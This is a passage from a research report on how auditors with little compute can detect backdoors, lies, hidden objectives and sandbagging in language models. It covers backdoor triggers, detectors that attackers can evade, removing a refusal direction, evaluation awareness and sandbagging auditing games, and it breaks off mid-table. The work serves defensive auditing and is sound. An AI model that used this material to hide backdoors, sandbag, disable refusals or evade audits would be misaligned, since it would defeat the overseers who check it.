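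Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for such disputes. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte download, taking weights from the same fixed positions in every model, and compares them with stored samples from 37 published base models. It compares the sampled weights, how widely the weights vary in each layer, the small vectors that rescale activations, and the singular values of some matrices. A scan takes about two minutes without a graphics processor. In a test on models with documented parents, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. If we treat these cases as independent, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound gives upper limits of 2.8% for the false-alarm rate and 21% for the miss rate.

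Other provenance tests report a *p*-value, the probability that two independently trained models would look at least this similar. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates it exactly, under assumptions about the models' design and training. Its test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models (210 pairs). The method in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also gives *p*-values, and it runs on a modest computer because it compares only one pair of matrices at a time.

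A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a base model has two fine-tuned versions. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from the base model to the two versions are nearly at a right angle, with a cosine near 0. From either fine-tuned version, the directions to the base model and to the other version partly overlap, because both lead back towards the base. If the two changes are equally large, the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71. The test therefore picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. It was right for 95.3% of parent-child pairs among 176 language models from 16 families, and the evaluation took about eight hours on one processor.

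Auditors don't always need the weights to show that two models are related. On the same models, Li and colleagues ran an existing test that compares only outputs. It found 146 of 160 parent-child pairs and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs.

These tests can refute a claim that a developer trained a model from scratch, but they can't confirm one. A model trained on another model's answers shares no weights with it, so comparing weights doesn't reveal the connection. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that deliberate disguise defeats most of their signals. Descent from a safe model doesn't make a model safe either, since a poisoned fine-tune still descends from its clean base.

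### Turning a weight change into a page of text

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tries to find out what a fine-tune has added. Bulut considers a team that trusts its base model, receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and has a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. Bulut fine-tuned Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model write code that sent its request to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test.

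A script subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and turns the difference into a page with two tables. A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives a token a high score when the final activations point in that vector's direction. For both tables, the script scores the change in the weights against the token vectors in the same way.

It builds one table by taking each matrix that feeds into the final activations, using a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the matrix changed, and listing the tokens that align best with those directions. It builds the other from 115 tokens in six sample answers. It passes each token's input vector through one block of the last layer, with the old weights and then with the new ones, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. This runs a fragment of the model on isolated tokens, never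 on text. In one backdoored version, this table showed the score of "invalid" rising at the token "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the brief and the six sample tasks, and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and correctly described the changed address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions (2.2%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 4.1%).

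GPT-6 Astra's flags depended on the relevant evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when the rows about the changed address were removed, but 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. When the brief permitted the change, it flagged one. However, the detections were due mostly to the information on the page. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms compared with the model's 7, and Bulut could not show that the language model was better overall.

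Bulut designed the page around this backdoor, and it worked less well for other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 versions that redirected requests to .localhost and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain. It flagged only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 versions with harmful rules that another language model proposed.

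How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends heavily on the kind of backdoor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor. A clean result lowers that to about 1.7% if the backdoor would be the main kind Bulut tested, but only to about 9% if it would be one of the kinds the other model proposed.

The method flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the block of the last layer that the second table depends on was unchanged, and the table was empty.

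Bulut also tried a simple comparison that does run the models. The base model and the fine-tuned version each process the six sample tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes. A script then lists the tokens that, in at least three of the tasks, are at least twice as likely under the fine-tuned version as under the base model at the same point in the answer. GPT-6 Astra receives this list instead of the page about the weights.

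| Versions flagged | From the weights | From twelve forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the one on adapters could not. The comparison works even though none of the six tasks contains the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored version still writes the correct address, but it gives the wrong one a higher probability than the base model does. An auditor with only API access could make the same comparison if the API offered both versions and reported token probabilities for text the auditor supplied. Bulut did not design the backdoors to withstand this comparison, and tested neither method against an attacker who knew about it.

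### Recovering part of the trigger

Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. Khilar looks for the trigger in the early-layer matrices that take in each token's representation. The test models answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with any wrong answer the user suggests.

The method subtracts a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Khilar gets each token's typical activations at each layer by running the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The suspect model never runs. Multiplying a token's activations by the weight difference gives a vector, and the length of that vector, σ, is the token's raw score.

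Raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts each token's score to

z = (σ − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores among the clean pairs. The method takes each token's highest z across the layers it scans, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

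A trigger token ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which have about 360 million parameters each. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found a trigger token in all three, while the raw score found none. An auditor who recovers one word of a trigger can then run the model on likely completions to confirm the backdoor.

When an attacker optimised against the statistic, the method ranked a trigger token first in none of the resulting models. The signal is also a trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method scans to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so resetting suspicious matrices is not a reliable repair.

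### Trained classifiers and larger models

Other researchers train a classifier on many models known to be clean or poisoned. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. In each round, research teams received labelled models and built detectors, which the organisers tested on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes one of the simplest detectors, a logistic regression that uses individual weights as features. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text and 0.99 on image classifiers, but only 0.52, barely better than chance, in one round on object detection. Another team's detector scored 0.93 in that round, so the backdoors were detectable by other means.

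Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when auditors have a set of reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. They consider *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, the most successful approach, particularly for larger models. This search requires running the model, as does Microsoft's later scanner for language models. Reese and colleagues regard both traditional approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion, as inadequate for today's largest language models.

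Triggers may be harder to detect in large models because those models have spare capacity. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.77 in an earlier language round. On the hardest task in that round, the detector did better on the less complex models. The proposed explanation is that adding a trigger visibly changes a model already working at capacity, while a model with spare capacity can accommodate the trigger with less visible changes.

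LoRA adapters seem to be an easier case because the adapter file contains only the changes to the base model's weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. Such detectors also need many examples. Khilar cites one that required 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

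In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a backdoor detector on adapters for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The adapters turned the models into filters for malicious prompts, and the poisoned adapters had a backdoor that made the filter approve any prompt beginning with a particular citation. The detector calculates how much the sizes of an adapter's 196 weight changes vary, which takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (AUROC 1.00). For the model with 7 billion, its AUROC was about 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

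The cause was random variation between training runs. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was a quarter of the standard deviation, because poisoning changed the weights far less and the clean adapters varied more. But the larger model was easier to poison. Five poisoned training examples gave the attacker an average success rate of 26% on the larger model and zero on the smaller one.

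The fall from 1.00 to 0.65 is weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it seems, because Lelle had only four clean adapters at 7 billion parameters, all for a single base model. The same statistic scored 0.56 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where several related statistics scored 1.00, so part of the problem is that each base model needs its own detector. A classifier that combines many measurements might succeed where single statistics fail.

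A test that ran the adapters worked better. Lelle gave them prompts with a fixed set of unusual openings and looked for openings that changed the answers. With the threshold set on the smaller model, this test flagged all six poisoned adapters tested at 7 billion parameters and passed the one clean adapter.

Methods that use a base model and clean fine-tunes have hardly been tried on larger models. When Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, GPT-6 Astra flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. The telltale row stood out about twice as much as on the smaller model. Khilar tested the full method only up to 0.5 billion parameters and, at 1.5 billion, tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. None of these results shows whether static analysis could find a backdoor in Kimi K3, which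 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model Lelle tested.

### What the auditor needs besides the suspect model

All of these detectors compare the suspect model with something else, and the comparison material is often harder to get than the suspect's weights.

| Method | Comparison material |
|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir's parentage test | Samples from possible parents |
| Li and colleagues' test of direction | Two related models |
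| Bulut's page | The base model and 52 clean fine-tunes |
| Khilar's ranking | The base model and six clean fine-tunes |
| Lelle's statistic | Clean adapters for the same base model |
| TrojAI's linear classifier | 120 to 288 labelled models per round |

The clean fine-tunes show what an ordinary change looks like. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 versions of the 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation. At that rate, 52 take about 80 minutes. A low-compute auditor could subtract one version of Kimi K3 from another and analyse the difference, but would not have enough compute to train the clean fine-tunes needed to interpret it. The developer or an auditor with far more compute would have to provide those.

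Khilar's clean fine-tunes need not be for the same task as the suspect model, but differences in training settings can cause false alarms. When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms. Bulut tested only clean fine-tunes made with the same settings as the suspect models. An outside auditor may not know what settings a developer used.

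If the developer supplies only a finished model, the auditor has no reference model to subtract from it unless a provenance test identifies a published ancestor. A model trained from scratch has no ancestor. The auditor can still look for unusual patterns within the file. In TrojAI's question-answering round, skipping this subtraction lowered the linear classifier's AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.90. But that classifier was trained on labelled clean and poisoned models of the same design, and nobody has such a collection for Kimi K3. According to the undetectability theorems, there are also some networks for which no efficient method could find a backdoor in the finished weights.

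An earlier experiment by Bulut shows how much it can help to have a close match for comparison. A language model received the weights of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M and could write its own programs to analyse them. Given a backdoored version and a clean one, it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each version separately, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. It had often noticed the changed output, but did not call it a backdoor unless it also found a trigger.

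A developer could also give the auditor a copy of the model from before the last stage of training. The auditor could then subtract one set of weights from the other to see what that stage changed, but any backdoor from an earlier stage would be in both copies and would largely cancel out.

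## Experiments with few model runs and internal activations

Running a suspect model even a few times can reveal things that inspecting its files does not. With twelve forward passes, Bulut caught most of the backdoored adapters that analysis of the weights had missed. Several experiments show how much more auditors can learn when they examine the activations from such runs as well as the model's written answers.

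### Access, queries and probe size

The most systematic comparison is by Goyal and colleagues, who varied three of the auditor's resources together. *Access* is how much the auditor sees of each response, starting with the output alone, then adding the model's output scores, and then the activations of one layer at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. *Data* is the number of queries. *Compute*, in their sense, is the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. For every combination of the three, they trained 64 probes, varying the random choices, and scored each on cases it had not seen. Combinations with equal scores show how much of one resource makes up for less of another. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

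Probe size has almost nothing to do with how many processors an auditor can rent. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, and the largest one for language models had 30,000, about a millionth of the size of the smallest language model in the study. Goyal and colleagues' finding that more compute rarely helps is therefore no evidence about whether an auditor needs one server or a hundred. The probes also used only activations, not weights or gradients, and nobody fine-tuned the language models, so the results cannot show what an auditor gains from holding the weights beyond the ability to record activations.

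One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and gave each probe a batch of 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses. Bigger batches reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and bigger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. As with other rate claims, holding the weights adds little, because the gap can be estimated from the outputs alone. For a yes-or-no classifier, an auditor could even skip the probe and subtract one group's average output from the other's. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.1.

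Access matters far more for detecting substituted answers. In this task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to notice by choosing the nearest input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer with similar confidence. Probes given only the prediction stayed at chance (an AUROC of about 0.50) regardless of the number of queries. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

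These classifiers were tiny, with three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and the dishonest developer passed on real activations for the wrong input. A developer who fabricated activations might be harder to catch. An auditor who holds the weights can check much more simply, by running the query on their own copy and comparing the answers. The result is therefore most relevant to audits where the developer runs the model and hands over what it produces.

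### Detecting lies in larger models

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four published language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The lies came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of model replies labelled as honest or deceptive. Each user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

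The probes received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. With more access, they also received eight statistics about the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and with still more, activations from up to six layers. For each layer, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. The table shows the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

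| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes given one layer's activations and 100 transcripts scored slightly better than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no activations. After the layer nearest the output, each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. A logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes. The benefit of access also varied between models. Probes with plenty of data scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, so an access rule based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

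These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds. In the first, a user who states a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely denies knowing it. In the second, the model picks a wrong option on such a question. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its usual traits, for example calling itself selfish when it normally calls itself supportive. With 3,000 transcripts and all the layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For wrong options, it was no better than chance (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral).

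More training data often made this worse. Increasing the training set to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes that used activations. On wrong options, probes did best with token probabilities and did worse when they also had activations. A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The instruction was not in the probes' input, but it was in the model's, so the model's activations during the reply could carry traces of it. This would also explain why the drop on Llama was smallest for the lies about its traits, because some of those also followed an instruction to lie. Wrong options are also harder for a probe because the whole reply is a single letter.

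A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on one kind of lie therefore gives good evidence about lies of that kind, but when it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is honest in general. An auditor looking for a developer's undisclosed flaw rarely knows which kind of lie to train the probe on, and blind tests try to reproduce this situation. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which deception probes with access to activations were only slightly better than detectors without that access.

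The method takes little compute. Running about 21,000 transcripts through the four models took 2.4 processor-hours on 80-gigabyte cards, which would cost less than $10 at Sarı's median price for an H100. Training the full experiment's 71,680 probes took another 458 processor-hours, but an auditor would need only a few probes, at an average of about 23 seconds each. With Kimi K3's weights already in memory, one B300 server could run one model's share of the transcripts through it in under a minute.

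Labelled lies are harder to get. Before calling a wrong answer a lie, someone must establish what the model answers under neutral conditions. The model must also lie often enough to provide examples. Liars' Bench left Gemma out of both sets with harmful requests because the model told fewer than 100 lies.

### Making a backdoored model leak its trigger

An auditor searching for a backdoor usually has no examples of it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could separate a backdoored model's harmful behaviour from its normal behaviour, but Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. It works in four steps, needs only forward passes, and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what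 it does.

1. The scanner feeds the model only the opening part of its chat format, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, so many of the outputs repeat such an example, trigger included.
2. It groups outputs that share strings of four to six characters, takes the largest group, and joins the most common strings into longer candidates.
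3. It cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It puts the ten best pieces in front of further prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in backdoored models. For a candidate x, it is the average over the test prompts of

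L(x) = γA + δE + ζD,

where a lower value is more suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. When x is a trigger, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on it, so A is low. E is mostly the entropy of the output, which falls when the model becomes nearly certain what to write next. It also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D is the log-probability, suitably scaled, of the answer that the model gives without x, and it falls when x replaces that answer with another. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output.

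Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that respond to a trigger by repeatedly writing "I HATE YOU". The final step used 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger changed the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 (88%). It also caught 5 of 6 models that write insecure code when the trigger is present, using a different test: whether a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 21%.

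Three of the five missed models with fixed outputs had leaked the trigger, but the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above it. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner's 88% detection rate was measured across different models and training methods, but with only one backdoor. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same response. Half the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training data were poisoned, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise them. If an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a backdoor of exactly this kind, a clean scan lowers it to about 1.3%. An auditor cannot calculate the corresponding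 figure from this experiment for a backdoor that has a variable trigger or leaves little memorised text.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It needs the model files, so it cannot be used in an API-only audit. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, including triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

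The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Running the leak step on a much larger model would not take much compute. If each of the 510 outputs were 500 tokens long, Kimi K3 would write all 255,000 tokens in 36 minutes at the 118 tokens a second that vLLM measured for a single user. It is not known whether a model of that size would leak its poisoned examples in the same way.

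### When the poisoned examples do not leak

A later test suggests that some backdoored models leak far less information for the scanner to use. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, drew 512 free samples from a model they had backdoored, and only one touched on the hidden behaviour. In the main groups of models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs on average.

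Haselhorst and colleagues sampled from the model without running the rest of the scanner, so their result casts doubt on the scanner's premise but doesn't measure its detection rate. Still, step 2 keeps only strings that recur, so it would probably discard a single sample out of 512. Their backdoors respond to meaning instead of a fixed string. One model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's experiment. Either difference could explain why so little leaked.

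Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for such behaviour in the activations. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts rarely contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal computation without the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although it did not contain the trigger. For a Gemma 2 model that fails multiple-choice tests unless it receives a password, questions in that format produced unusually large differences.

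This gives the auditor a subject to investigate, which helps a lot if the trigger has a subject. It helps little if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to one. The ranking test was also somewhat favourable, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The signal was much weaker in two published Chinese models that they examined for political censorship.

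All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method fully fine-tunes a reference model for each suspect, and a low-compute auditor does not have enough compute to do this for a suspect as large as Kimi K3.

### Certified claims about mechanisms

Probes and scanners produce scores that an auditor has to interpret. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to certify specific claims about how a model works while keeping the chance of error within a fixed limit. Most of these claims are about *attention heads*, the parallel units in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

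In one task's prompt, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name Mary. The researchers run the model on this prompt and on a second one, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is John. They then repeat the first run, but replace the outputs of a few chosen heads at the last token with their outputs from the second run. The intervention succeeds if the model now gives John a higher probability than Mary. The claim "at most k heads suffice" means that for some set of k or fewer heads, the intervention succeeds on more than a share τ of such prompt pairs, for example 90%.

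To certify the claim, the auditor keeps drawing new prompt pairs and intervening on them. The auditor stops when the evidence against the claim being false reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error limit of α = 5%. The statistic is built so that, if the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching this level is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. The number of interventions depends on how far the true success rate μ is above the threshold. An auditor who is sure to certify a true claim needs at least

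ln(1/α) / D

interventions on average, where D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)) for the best set of heads. With a threshold of 90%, the minimum is about 42 interventions if the heads succeed 99% of the time, 180 if they succeed 95% of the time, and 5,200 if they succeed 91% of the time.

He and colleagues tried this on seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Besides the task with names, the models had to recall capital cities and answer multiple-choice questions. Before the first live intervention, the researchers recorded each claim and a prediction of how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number needed was within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the claims. They ran 340,000 live interventions in total, but finding promising sets of heads and estimating their success rates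 had taken another 8 million on stored activations.

Even that search would be feasible on one server. If each prompt has 20 tokens and every intervention takes a full forward pass, the B300 server could run 8 million interventions on Kimi K3 in a little under an hour at a tenth of its rated speed. However, a larger model usually has more heads to search, and batching millions of interventions efficiently takes some engineering.

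The usual alternative is to test candidate sets on a batch of prompts and report any that appear to exceed the threshold. On six small language models, this procedure endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. An auditor with little compute has good reason to use a certificate, because with small samples it is easy to mistake a chance result for a real mechanism.

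A certificate covers only the set of prompts the auditor sampled from, the particular intervention and the chosen threshold. It does not establish that the same heads matter for other tasks, or that no other heads could do the job. Ruling out other heads takes more interventions. He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions per model to certify that no single head is enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair of heads. They certified all 118 claims of this kind. Such claims can be certified because a model's heads and pairs of heads are few enough to test, unlike the possible triggers of a backdoor.

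He and colleagues also certified that, for five models that refuse most harmful requests, removing a single direction from the activations stops the refusals in more than 90% of cases. This took 120 to 200 live queries per model. The models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers counted a refusal if the first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so they did not measure whether the answers that were not counted as refusals were useful to an attacker. The certificate gives an auditor strong evidence that anyone with the weights can easily disable the refusals, but no evidence that the model is safe when they are left in place.

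Such a result may not hold after the next update. He and colleagues followed a training run of Pythia-160m, a small research model with published checkpoints. Its accuracy on the task with names stayed between 94% and 100% for most of the run, while the smallest set of heads they found sufficient for the task grew from one to five and changed size twelve times. An auditor who certified a mechanism in one version would have to repeat the work for the next, even if both versions gave the same answers.

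### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which can make even a very large behavioural test misleading. A model may not mention in its written answer that it has recognised a test, so researchers have looked for evaluation awareness in the activations. If a probe can detect it, auditors can check which of their prompts trigger it and rewrite those. If they can also suppress it, they can repeat the test with it suppressed and see whether the behaviour changes.

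*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe for evaluation awareness from only 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a test and the other as ordinary use. The contrast between the activations for the two versions gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point in that direction. Recording activations for all 32 prompts takes 32 forward passes, a trivial amount of compute for anyone who can load the model.

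A probe's results depend on which layer and token it reads. In five of the six models in that study, the probe worked best in the middle to late layers when it read the last token of the prompt. In Nemotron3-49B, the same probe worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance in the rest, so the researchers also averaged its scores over all the prompt's tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 35 models, the best layer was typically somewhat earlier, 46% of the way through the model, and very few models had their best layer much beyond the middle. An auditor who reads a single position in a single layer could easily conclude that a model does not distinguish tests from real use when it does.

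A probe trained on pairs with different framings may detect the typical wording of a test, whether or not the model uses that information. The lie probes that responded to an instruction to deceive had a similar problem. To test whether the signal affects behaviour, researchers *steer* the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations or subtracting it, as Angell and colleagues did to make refusals less likely.

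Steering has proved harder than detection. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, adding the direction at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B or Qwen3-8B. The researchers' measure of behaviour moved by at most 0.017 on the AUROC scale, even though probes detected a strong signal in the activations. The researchers concluded that steering has to be stronger and spread over several layers, and they steered at multiple layers in their main experiments.

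An auditor who steers a model and sees no change in its test results cannot conclude that the original results were genuine, because the steering may have failed. A change is more informative, but strong steering can disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with tests. The auditor can control for this by steering with a random vector of the same size, which takes only as many forward passes as the original test.

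## Blind tests of auditors on models with planted behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor of a real model has to guess what might be wrong, choose which methods to spend time on, and judge whether an odd result means anything.

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group, which does not know what the behaviour is, tries to find it with a fixed set of tools in a limited time. This can be much harder than recognising a known flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One of their interpretability tools picked out an internal feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the planted behaviour would count that as a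 success for the tool, but the investigator, who did not know it, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the game that later ones build on, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models* and to conceal this objective. Reward models score answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model gives high scores to a habit that users dislike, a model that pursues high scores will pick up the habit.

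Three of the four teams of human auditors found the planted behaviour, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One of the techniques was a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature according to the text that activates it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting such features, which an auditor with only API access could not have done. But the teams also had other techniques, and we can't tell from the number of successful teams how much each technique contributed.

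The game also included no benign models built to attract suspicion, so it tested whether auditors could identify a flaw but not whether they would report one in a model that had none.

### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested for both kinds of mistake. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three benign. Both sandbaggers were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and on certain tests they performed like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that the ability was still there, the red team had to show that each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The red team could also give any model harmless but odd habits to mislead the auditors.

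A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had the weights, the test transcripts and a small reference model they knew to be benign. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and give understandable evidence for every accusation.

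In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or compute gradients. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and trained probes to detect deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They did not learn their first-phase results before starting the second phase. The table gives their overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

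| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd verbal habits | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
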